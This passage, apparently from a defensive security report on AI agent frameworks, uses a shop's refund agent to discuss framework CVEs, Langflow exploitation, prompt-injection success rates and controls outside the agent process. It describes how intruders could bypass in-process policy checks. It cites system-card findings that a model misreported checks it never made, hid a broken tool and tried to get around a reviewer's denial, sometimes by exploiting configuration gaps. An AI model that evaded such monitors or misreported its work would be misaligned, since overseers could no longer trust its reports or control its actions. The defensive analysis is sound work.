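Published records show no attacks using the two Semantic Kernel flaws outside research. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed exploitation as "none" for both, but rated their potential technical impact as "total". Those assessments are weak evidence on their own because CISA made each within three days of publication, before attackers had much time to react. Microsoft's entry of March 2026 also lists the search flaw as not exploited and unlikely to be. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), a summary by a cloud security company, showed neither flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities as of August.

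For the LangChain flaw, neither Cyata's report nor the advisory mentions any attacks.

A successful attack could easily have gone unnoticed because it would have begun with an ordinary message to an agent and continued inside the agent's own process, which many companies don't monitor closely. Microsoft warns that upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone exploited the flaw beforehand. It advises companies to work out when they ran a vulnerable version and to search that period for unexpected programs or network connections started by the agent. If they find any, they should replace every password and key the agent could reach.

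Attackers may also have had easier options. The Stack (2026) reported in June that attackers had exploited three flaws that year in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents. One of them let attackers write files to the server through an ordinary web request, with no model involved. An attack that goes through a model has to make the model produce a particular value, and the same message may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Exploiting a flaw in an exposed server doesn't involve that uncertainty, which makes it more attractive to anyone attacking many companies at once.

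## Flaws in stored state, file loading and exposed servers

Much of an agent framework is ordinary server software that saves conversations in a database, loads prompts from files and answers web requests. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of these parts may be able to get in without tricking the model. For example, an outsider could copy the shop's customer database even if the shop's model ignored every injected instruction.

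The flaws are well-known types. In database query injection, such as SQL injection, the database runs part of an outsider's text as a command. Path traversal lets an outsider make a program access a file outside its intended directory. Unsafe deserialization rebuilds stored objects in a way that lets whoever wrote the stored data run code. Missing authentication means a server carries out a sensitive request without checking who sent it.

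### Saved state in LangGraph

LangGraph's checkpointer saves an agent's state at each step, so a refund can wait overnight for a clerk's approval. An application can also retrieve and filter saved states, for example to show a customer's earlier conversations.

Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, described a flaw in that filter, CVE-2025-67644, on 11 June. Porat, who had also found LangChain's serialization flaw, was by then at the security firm Check Point. When LangGraph stored its states in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the application, it sent the filter's values separately from the query text, as a parameterized query should, but inserted the field names directly into that text. An outsider who could choose those names could change the query and make it return forged data as if it were a saved state.

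The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was that the code for turning a saved state back into objects could run code specified in the saved data. This would matter much less if only LangGraph could write that data. The query flaw removed that protection, so an outsider could combine the two flaws to run code on the server. A third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, was the same kind of query injection in the version that stores states in Redis, another database.

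According to Check Point, the chain worked only against self-hosted applications that used SQLite or Redis and let users control the filter passed to `get_state_history()`. LangChain's managed hosting service uses PostgreSQL, so the chain didn't affect it. Porat found less serious query problems in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, and LangChain fixed those too.

A shop would have been safe from this chain if it used the checkpointer only to pause refunds, or if its history page always filtered by an account number taken from the customer's login. It would have been at risk if the page let the visitor's browser send the whole filter, which is a convenient way to build a flexible search.

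Porat reported the three flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite query on 10 December, which broke the chain, and released the Redis fix ten weeks later. It fixed the loading code on 5 March 2026. The safe versions are 3.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` and 1.0.2 of `langgraph-checkpoint-redis`. For the loading flaw, Porat names both `langgraph` 1.0.10 and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, which are separate packages, so a developer should check both.

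Anyone who updated regularly was already protected when Porat published the details. But other researchers had independently found two of the flaws in late 2025, and an attacker could have done the same.

The damage would have gone well beyond one bad refund. According to Check Point, an attacker who compromises such a server gains the agent's keys, every stored conversation, the customer records it can reach and a foothold in the company's network. The shop's keys include the one for its card processor, which the attacker could use without going through `issue_refund` or its ownership check. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so developers have to put a login or gateway in front of it.

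### Prompt files in LangChain

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for Cyera dated 26 March, describes three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. One, CVE-2026-34070, is a path traversal flaw in old LangChain functions that load a prompt from a configuration. The configuration can name other files to include, and LangChain didn't check where those files were, so someone who could influence the configuration could read files from the server.

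LangChain's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, describes two limits on the attack. The functions read only `.txt` files for templates and `.json` or `.yaml` files for examples, though JSON and YAML files often store settings and may contain passwords. The attack also works only if the application accepts prompt configurations that a user can influence. The shop's refund agent has no reason to accept them, but a service that lets customers design their own assistants might.

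The fix is in version 1.2.22 of `langchain-core`, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2193* (2026). The affected functions were undocumented legacy code that LangChain had already replaced. The newer functions had the serialization flaw CVE-2025-68664 until December 2025, so switching to them before then would have replaced one vulnerability with another.

Tokarev argues that the biggest threat to companies' AI data may lie in the "foundational plumbing" around the model rather than in clever prompt injections. CVE-2026-34070 is weak evidence for this, because few applications would meet the conditions for exploiting it. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125664 Path traversal in LangChain* (2026) listed no public exploit for it as of April. Langflow provides much stronger evidence for Tokarev's argument.

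### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool, now maintained under IBM, for building agents by connecting components on a web page. It runs as a server that outsiders can often reach. Components can contain Python, so Langflow runs code in normal use, and its security depends on who is allowed to submit that code.

Langflow lets a builder publish an agent that anyone can run without logging in. In CVE-2026-33017, the server also accepted a new definition of the agent from the visitor and ran the code in it without a sandbox. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* distinguishes this flaw from CVE-2025-3248, in which a different part of the server ran outsiders' code. Langflow had fixed that earlier flaw by requiring a login for that part of the server, but it couldn't simply do the same for a feature meant for the public. Version 1.9.0 fixes CVE-2026-33017.

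The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC, and the security firm Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours. The first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) notes that nobody had published attack code by then, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory's description. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. Some attacks only tested whether the server was vulnerable, while others collected passwords and keys.

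The attacks on decoys show how little time an operator had to react, but six addresses is a small sample and doesn't show how many real companies lost data. Sysdig puts the median time for organizations to install a fix at about 20 days. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March and, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, gave US federal civilian agencies until 8 April to fix it.

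Attackers took much longer to start exploiting CVE-2026-0768. The flaw also let outsiders run code without logging in, this time through the component that checks custom Python, and gave that code full control of the system. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, a researcher reported the flaw in July 2025, and it became public in January 2026 without a fix. GCVE (2026) dates the first known exploitation to 29 August. Within days, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 360 attempts on its decoys in the UK, many of them looking for credentials.

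Langflow released stricter code checks on 1 September, in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0. But according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*, the maintainers hadn't confirmed that the checks fixed the flaw. Holm Security advised users to upgrade anyway, take Langflow off the public internet and replace any keys on a server that had been exposed.

VulnCheck's researchers have the broadest record of these attacks. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, counted one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and eleven more by mid-August. CVE-2026-0768 then made thirteen in all. These are six of them:

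| Flaw | Severity score | First listed as exploited | Added to CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | 8 June 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9.8 | 29 August 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |

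VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws. That number measures how much scanning attackers did, not how many companies they broke into. The researchers also found hundreds of real Langflow servers on the internet that were still vulnerable.

They followed two intruders closely. One got into a decoy eight days after it went online, installed remote-access software and collected credentials. The other used the server to mine cryptocurrency, switched off its audit log and began scanning for further targets. Neither needed the server to be running an agent, since the first wanted the keys that agent builders tend to store on such machines and the second wanted computing power.

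### Automatic login

Some of the trouble came from Langflow's automatic login, a default setting that gives every visitor administrator access without a password. This is convenient for a developer trying the tool on a laptop but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), from 2 July, lists the consequence as CVE-2026-9103, which let anyone who could reach a server with the default settings get an administrator's access token valid for a year. IBM (2026) gave a separate number, CVE-2026-9198, to the combination of this automatic login and a feature that ran submitted code. Attackers were using that combination by early August. IBM named version 1.10.1 as the fix for both.

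Automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released on 22 October, although a description in the code warned that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". Version 1.13.0, released the same day, turned it off by default.

IBM published another bulletin on 28 October, covering four flaws in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two scored 9.8 and required no account. One let outsiders bypass authentication, and the other let them run code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), IBM attributed one of the four to an incomplete fix to an automatic-login control. IBM offered no workaround and did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable, so operators who had already turned it off still had to upgrade. Neither of the two worst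 flaws was in CISA's catalogue at the end of October.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes another flaw that let a logged-in user access data without authorization. It affects versions up to and including 1.13.0 and is fixed in 1.13.1.

The maintainers of LangChain and Agent Framework can argue that they can't know which refunds a shop allows when they write a general library. That argument doesn't justify automatic login, Langflow's old default, because hardly any public server should give strangers administrator access. A better argument for the default is that a password makes a tool harder to try, and that the documentation explained how to secure a real deployment. But the hundreds of vulnerable servers suggest that many operators didn't follow those instructions.

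### AutoJack and the same-machine assumption

Developers often run tools on their own computers without a login because they assume nobody else can reach them. Microsoft's June post on AutoGen Studio, a web interface for building prototypes with AutoGen, describes an attack in which a browsing agent makes that assumption false. Microsoft's researchers called the attack AutoJack.

A development version of AutoGen Studio included a local service for starting MCP tool servers. The service checked that connections appeared to come from the same machine, which is a reasonable defence against a hostile page in the developer's own browser, but Microsoft found that a page opened by an agent browsing from that machine could pass the check. The service also skipped the login, even if the developer had turned one on for the rest of AutoGen Studio, and started whatever program the connection specified.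 A hostile page opened by the agent could therefore run programs on the developer's computer.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a user gave a summarizing agent a link, and loading the page was enough for the attack to work, even if the model followed no instruction on it. An attacker might use prompt injection to get the agent to open the page, but a better-trained model would still open links that its user asked it to summarize.

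The fix keeps the program settings on the server, so a connection can no longer supply them, and makes the service use the normal login. The maintainers applied it before any package on the Python Package Index included the service. Microsoft checked the current published release, 0.4.2.2, and found that it didn't contain the service. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its development code during a limited period were exposed, and Microsoft describes no attacks on them.

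AutoJack has no known victims, but it shows a risk in a common design. If the shop's developer used a laptop to test an agent that opens links from customer mail, a stranger could reach any unprotected database or debugging tool on that laptop. Microsoft advises requiring a login even for local services and running the browsing agent under a separate account or in a container.

### Which flaws attackers have used

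All the known attacks in this record were on Langflow. Porat's report mentions none on LangGraph, and there are no known attacks using the Semantic Kernel flaws outside research.

The most likely reason is that Langflow is a complete server that answers the same requests in the same way wherever it is installed, so an attacker can write one program and run it against the whole internet. LangGraph is a library used inside other applications. To use the chain Porat found, an attacker would first have to find an application with a suitable history page and the right database behind it, and the next application would probably need a different approach. Langflow's users also tend to put it on the internet deliberately, because sharing an agent with outsiders is one of its features.

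But attacks on Langflow are also easier to notice, because a security firm can install a copy as a decoy to catch them. That isn't possible for the thousands of private applications built on LangGraph, each with its own web pages, so an attack on one of those might never appear in any public record. Even on a decoy, detection can be slow. The first intruder got into VulnCheck's decoy on 20 May, but VulnCheck didn't investigate and list the flaw as exploited until 8 June.

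I would not read the record as proof that code libraries are safe.

The two groups differ mostly in exposure, which depends on the deployment. A self-hosted LangGraph server on the internet without a login would face much the same risk as Langflow, while a Langflow server that only a few employees can reach is much harder to attack. For a company that builds on LangChain, a forgotten test server with a public address is probably a more urgent problem than an outdated library behind a login.

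### Why scores and counts are poor measures of harm

A CVSS score usually covers one flaw. The Hacker News (2026) lists the two LangGraph flaws at 7.3 and 6.8, but together they could give an outsider control of the server. A company that fixed only flaws scored 9 or higher would have left both in place. Semantic Kernel's search flaw scored 9.9, although no attack using it is known.

Severity scores are of some use, since all thirteen exploited Langflow flaws scored 8.4 or higher, but they don't include how many servers are exposed or whether anyone is attacking them. CVE-2026-0768 scored 9.8, and in January CISA assessed that no one was exploiting it. By September the danger to an exposed server was much greater, but the score was the same. In its July bulletin, IBM tells customers that they are responsible for assessing the impact.

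Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-9103* gives an estimate of 0.4% for the automatic-login flaw. Attackers did use automatic login, but the official record lists those attacks under CVE-2026-9198, the number for the combination. The estimate may therefore be correct for CVE-2026-9103 but misleading for anyone running the software.

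Lists of exploited flaws are closer to a measure of harm, but they disagree. At the end of October, CISA's catalogue contained only six of the thirteen Langflow flaws known to have been exploited. CISA also added CVE-2025-34291 about four months after VulnCheck did. The increase from one exploited flaw to thirteen is partly real, but VulnCheck also began running Langflow decoys in 2026, which increases the number of attacks recorded.

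CVE counts are the weakest evidence of how secure a framework is. On 29 October, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws. These flaws already existed, and publishing them helped users by showing which versions to avoid. One bad default can also lead to several CVEs, as automatic login did, while Microsoft issued none for the saved-session flaw in Agent Framework. A framework may have few CVEs because it is well written or because researchers haven't looked at it much.

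Nor do the counts include mistakes in private code, such as a refund function without an ownership check.

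## Enforcement outside the framework

Most of the protections described so far run in the same process as the shop's agent. The operating system keeps one process (a running program) from changing another's memory, but nothing comparable separates the parts of a single Python process. The framework, the middleware, the ownership check in `issue_refund` and the card-processor key share the same memory, so any code running there can alter or skip the rest.

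This makes no difference if an attacker has only fooled the model. The model can request an improper refund, but it can't rewrite the function that checks the request. But if the attacker achieves remote code execution, their code could disable or bypass the ownership check.

If an intruder compromised the agent's process, a check in another process, in the operating system, on the network or at the payment service would still run. The intruder could get past that check only by exploiting a second flaw, or if the check relied on unverified data from the agent's process.

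Checks inside the agent's process have better information than checks outside it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor inside the process, with rules that refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls. Monitors in the operating system traditionally work with system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to open files or use the network. But Hempel, Loose and colleagues point out in *Kairos* (2026) that when an agent writes and runs a script, the script's own actions never pass through a hook on tool calls.

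### Five outside controls on the shop agent

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, which covers Claude Code and the Agent SDK, describes running the whole agent inside an isolated environment and recommends keeping credentials and other valuable things outside it. The environment can be a container, which gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Anthropic's sample container has a read-only file system, except for temporary space that is erased when the container stops. It also limits the agent to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes.

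An intruder who took over the shop's agent in the container couldn't read other files on the server or leave behind a program that would survive a restart. They would still have access to everything the shop had put in the container, and Anthropic warns that even a read-only code folder may contain passwords and keys. A container also doesn't stop a tricked model from refunding the wrong order, because refunds are part of the agent's job.

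Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let an intruder escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Firecracker, a small virtual machine that Anthropic lists among the options, starts in under 125 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for each model response. Any isolation also depends on what is allowed to cross the boundary, as the Semantic Kernel file flaw showed.

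A network allowlist limits where the agent can send data. In Anthropic's stricter design, the container has no network connection, only a channel to a proxy on the host, which forwards requests only to approved addresses. For the shop, these would be the model provider, the mail service, the order database and the card processor. An intruder who had copied the day's orders couldn't upload them to their own server, but could still use the approved mail service to email the orders to themselves.

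Code inside Anthropic's lightweight sandbox may also be able to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist. By default, the sandbox's proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A proxy that decrypts the traffic closes this gap, but the operator then has to manage certificates for it.

The proxy can hold the shop's credentials too. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key on the way out. An intruder in the agent's process can't steal the key, because it was never there, and loses access once the shop shuts the process down. Until then, the intruder can still send refund requests, and the proxy will add the key to each one.

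Some credentials have to be in the agent's process, and these should expire quickly. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, part of the documentation for its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes an agent that receives an email token for one task and still holds it during the next. Someone who compromises the agent during the second task also gets access to the email. A token that expires after ten minutes gives an attacker less time to use it, but doesn't prevent an attack before it expires.

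Database permissions can restrict an account to certain rows, such as one customer's orders. During a run for Alice, `look_up_order` would then return nothing for Ben's order number, even if an intruder controlled the process. But something outside the agent has to establish that the run is for Alice, because an intruder who controls the agent's process could name Ben instead. The shop's server could do this by obtaining a short-lived credential for Alice's rows before it starts the run. Even then, row limits wouldn't stop an undeserved refund on Alice's own order.

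*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tests finer limits of this sort, using a proxy between an agent and a business system. The proxy can filter records, remove fields and block calls based on their arguments. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only narrow it. The researchers ran four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. All the agents in the main comparison had data-handling rules in their prompts.

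Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change occurred in the business system, in 57.6% of trials without the proxy and 0.2% with it. The proxy reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share completed without a leak or forbidden change rose by about 22 percentage points. The proxy couldn't stop the model from inferring protected values it had never received, which happened in four answers. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the proxy, but all their results come from the simplified version they released.

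The payment service can limit refunds. Suppose it limits the shop's key to $100 per refund and $500 a day. A $900 refund then fails, whether the request came from a tricked model, an intruder or someone with a stolen key. A $40 refund to the wrong customer still goes through, and the daily limit allows twelve of these. For the limits to hold, the key must not have permission to change them.

If the payment service doesn't offer such limits, the shop can run a small refund service in a separate process and give only that service the key. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which a custom tool forwards the agent's request to a service outside the boundary. The shop could also move its ownership check into the refund service, where code that took over the agent couldn't switch it off.

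### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft released an open-source toolkit that checks an agent's actions against a developer's rules before they run. According to *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026), it attaches to hooks frameworks already provide, such as LangChain's callbacks and Agent Framework's middleware. A Microsoft employee's follow-up post, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), reports more than 20 adapters, including one for Semantic Kernel. Rules can make an agent read-only, limit it to 100 calls a minute, or require two people to approve a deletion. The supplied rules are samples that developers must adapt.

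*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a sample application for retail customer service with rules against refund fraud, which is close to what the shop needs. Siddique, who created the toolkit, presents running in the agent's process, with "no sidecars, no proxies", as an advantage. Checking a rule takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

The toolkit uses operating-system terms such as "kernel" and privilege "rings". In a computer, the processor enforces these rings, but ordinary Python code enforces the toolkit's. Microsoft's *Architecture* acknowledges that "the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter", as it is for LangChain and other Python frameworks. According to *AgentKernel*, any code with access to the interpreter can therefore change the rules, skip the check or call the tools directly.

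For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container, with the toolkit inside. An intruder could still disable the toolkit but would then have to get out of the container. In the arrangement mosiddi describes, the toolkit's policy engine runs in a second container beside the agent's, which keeps the rules out of the intruder's reach. This arrangement protects the refunds only if the agent can't pay them without going through the second container. Otherwise, an intruder who has the card-processor key could bypass the policy engine and issue refunds directly.

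Microsoft launched the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents, but the company also acknowledges several limits. The toolkit doesn't detect an injected instruction that has changed the model's reasoning. It evaluates each action separately, so it can miss a leak through several permitted calls. It doesn't track which credentials an agent holds, and its log records which actions the agent attempted, not whether they succeeded.

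Moving the same rules to another process wouldn't fix any of these gaps. A proxy that judged each call separately would miss the same leak unless it had data labels or some other record of earlier steps. Running in the same process as the agent does leave the toolkit vulnerable to code that takes over that process.

If a developer installs Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit but loads no rules, it allows every action, though its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can escape rules that match tools by name. A strict mode, which denies anything not listed, prevents both problems. The toolkit doesn't start in that mode, although Microsoft's launch post advised making security "the default, not an add-on".

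### AgentKernel's separate kernel

*AgentKernel* proposes moving the checks into a separate trusted component that controls all access to the model, the tools and stored data. An agent's permissions are the overlap of three sets:

S = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context

In the shop example, the developer might declare that the agent can look up orders and pay refunds, the operator might limit refunds to $100, and the context of Alice's run might exclude Ben's order. The agent can do only what all three allow, so an overly permissive setting in one can't loosen the limits set by the others.

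Before a tool runs, the component converts these permissions into a list of allowed files and network addresses. It enforces the list with eBPF, which runs small checks inside the Linux kernel, and the same limits apply to any program the tool starts. Malicious code hidden in `look_up_order` could contact the order database but not an attacker's server. Without these limits, it would be hard to stop a tool that passes a check on its arguments and then does something else.

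The paper reports no evaluation, describing performance and security tests as "pending", and nobody has formally verified the properties it states. The component that everyone would have to trust is large and includes two checks made by language models. The proposal also depends on the agent having no other route to its tools, so one key forgotten in the agent's container could let the agent bypass the controls.

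Developers can also embed AgentKernel in the agent's application as a library, according to the paper. This option seems to conflict with the paper's criticism of Microsoft's toolkit, unless the keys and the enforcement stay in another process.

### Two refunds of the same size

The main objection to controls outside the framework is that they observe an agent's operations but not their purpose. A proper $40 refund and an improper one both use the same kind of encrypted connection to send the card processor a valid request for the same amount. *AgenticOS* (2026) makes this point about system calls, which are neutral in isolation. *AgentSight* (2025) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between an agent's intent and what the operating system can observe.

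Hempel and colleagues provide some evidence of what the gap costs. Their monitor, Kairos, runs an agent in a virtual machine and applies fixed rules to its file changes and network requests. If the rules can't settle whether an action is proper, Kairos passes the decision to a separate language model, which receives the user's task and a record of the agent's earlier steps. Where possible, the agent meanwhile continues on a temporary copy, so that its later actions can inform the decision. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1:

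| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls in the framework | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos with the reviewing model | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos refusing every unsettled action | About the same as with the reviewing model | 42.7% |

Fixed rules alone prevented the agent from completing about half of its ordinary work, which supports the objection. Giving the reviewer the user's task restored that work with no measurable loss of security. But AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers had to give Kairos the name and arguments of each tool call. A monitor around a real virtual machine would receive only file operations and network requests, which would probably make purposes harder to infer. The test also provides little evidence about how well the virtual machine would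 contain an intruder.

On a related benchmark, attackers who rewrote their injections over several rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence and 52.4% without one. The attacks that still worked were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, much as the shop's agent has to act on its mail.

The reply to the objection is that the two layers can be used together. *AgentKernel* argues that checks on meaning alone can be bypassed, while checks on system calls alone cannot take meaning into account. Unless an intruder takes over the shop's process, its code can use the mail, the order and the conversation to reject an improper refund. If an intruder does take over, the payment limit still caps refund losses at $500 a day.

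The objection is also stronger against some outside controls than others. A network proxy can't tell who bought the lamp, but a separate refund service can run the ownership check. The service can reject a $40 refund on Ben's order and pay one on Alice's, as long as it doesn't rely on the agent to identify the customer.

A clerk would still have to judge from the photo whether Alice's lamp arrived cracked. The clerk's screen should fetch that photo directly from the mail server, because an attacker who has compromised the agent's process could substitute a photo from another complaint.

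## Whether model alignment matters when the framework is insecure

The shop's developer can put a good deal of ordinary code between the model and the money, from the ownership check in `issue_refund` to the refund limits at the payment service. It is fair to ask whether the model's training still matters after that. A developer who thinks it hardly does could argue from four premises:

1. Agents do harm through tool calls.
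2. Every tool call passes through the framework.
3. The framework can refuse a call whatever the model outputs.
4. Nobody can rely on the model to refuse.

If all four premises are true, the framework determines whether harm occurs, and a better model only reduces the number of actions the framework has to block. The premises apply quite well to a refund sent to the wrong customer, but poorly to other parts of the agent's work.

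### Harm without a tool call

Suppose a customer asks in a shop's chat window whether she can keep using a lamp with a cracked base. If the model answers that the lamp is safe, she may get an electric shock, even though no tool has run. An emailed answer would at least pass through the `send_reply` tool, where code could check the recipient. But a fixed rule can't determine whether the advice is right, and a guardrail that uses another model can make the same mistake.

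Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate attacks that only elicit unsafe text from attacks that change what an application does. A jailbreak may make a chatbot without tools produce forbidden content, while the same jailbreak can make an agent send or run something. The first premise covers only harm from such actions, which is most of what is new about agents, since chatbots could already give bad advice. The shop's agent, however, gives advice as well as taking actions.

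A model can also do harm by misreporting its own work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, describes a test on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. The test counted misleading final responses, such as claiming to have verified something the model never checked. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol gave such responses about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it about ten times as often as Astra.

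Such a report could undermine the shop's approval step. If the agent writes that it compared the photo with the catalogue, a busy clerk may not look at the photo. The framework would then run the refund because the clerk had approved it, with every check working as designed.

### Calls the framework can't refuse

The second premise holds for the shop's four functions, but not for tools that the model provider hosts or for what a model-written program does once it is running. The shop can avoid both problems by leaving such tools out, but a coding agent would be of little use without them.

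The third premise requires a rule a developer can write down, but no such rule can determine whether a photo shows a broken lamp. The framework can pass that question to a clerk or a second model, but the answer may depend partly on what the first model wrote about the case.

Enforcing safety controls in the framework also requires the framework itself to be secure, and Microsoft called the model "not a security boundary" after two flaws in its own framework. The argument is therefore stronger if it covers any code outside the model, including controls that run outside the agent's process.

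Blocking a call stops only that call, and the model determines what the agent tries next. OpenAI tested this with Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. Each test began just after a denial, with a message telling the agent not to attempt similar actions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the denial, in a test that OpenAI built after that model's training had ended.

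The same faulty configuration was therefore harmless with one model but not with the other. Without an attacker, a gap in the code causes damage only if the model uses it, so the model's training matters more when the framework is insecure.

### How often models follow injected text

The fourth premise is true if relying on a model means having a guarantee. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder. But a shop is still much safer with a model that follows one injected instruction in 1,000 than with one that follows one in 50.

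AI labs now publish such frequencies, and the figures below come from 2026 system cards. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests how well models resist attacks.

| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injections | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests, safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
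| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent, safeguards off | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent, safeguards on | 0.5% of attempts |

Both companies report rapid improvement. In the Gray Swan tests, the rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The results don't show that Opus 5 is safer than Astra, because the companies may have used different selections of attacks and different safeguards. Anthropic has also released newer models since July.

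Astra's 0.21% result probably overstates its robustness, because OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's attacks in this test too. Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside OpenAI, succeeded more often.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5, which is good news, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. If attackers could succeed in 2% of similar scenarios, a test of that size would still have no successes about 7% of the time.

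Of the two Opus 4.8 figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's card, 31.5% is the rate for the model alone and 0.5% is the rate for the model with Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic built those checks for its browser agent, so a developer who calls the same model through LangChain may not get them. Before relying on a published rate, the developer has to find out whether it includes such checks.

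### A thousand attempts on the shop

A short calculation shows how the model and the checks combine. Suppose the model follows an injected instruction with probability p, and the shop's checks then miss the resulting call with probability q. One attempt succeeds with probability pq and fails with probability 1 − pq. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

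1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Someone who writes a small program could easily send the shop 1,000 emails. With n = 1,000, the formula gives these results:

| Model follows the injection (p) | Checks miss the call (q) | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 86.5% | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 (no checks) | 63.2% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 (no checks) | Over 99.9% | 20 |
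| Any value | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two values of p are illustrative but plausible. If attempts were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt, and Opus 5's 2.0% to about 0.13%. Gray Swan selected strong attacks, so an ordinary fraudster's email would probably succeed less often.

In the formula, p and q have the same effect, so making the model 20 times more resistant reduces the average number of successes as much as making the checks 20 times better. This weakens the claim that only the framework matters, because laboratories have recently made large improvements in p, and the shop gets them by switching models.

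The last row, however, supports the claim. An ownership check that always works gives q = 0 for refunds on other people's orders, so the model's resistance has no effect on them. No training method has produced a provably zero p. But the ownership check doesn't help when a customer falsely says her lamp is broken, because she did place the order. The value of q then depends on how well a clerk or a reviewing model detects such lies, and p matters again.

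To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the shop would need pq to be at most about 0.00001. Even with p = 0.001, its checks could miss no more than one call in 100. Whether the shop needs that much protection depends on the damage a successful attack would do. Two improper $40 refunds would be a nuisance, but a single stolen copy of the customer database would be a serious loss.

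### Why the attempts aren't independent

The formula can be checked against published tests with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks on that model, and VentureBeat gives success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its screen without safeguards. These models are older, but the pattern is useful.

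| Model | One attempt | After repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

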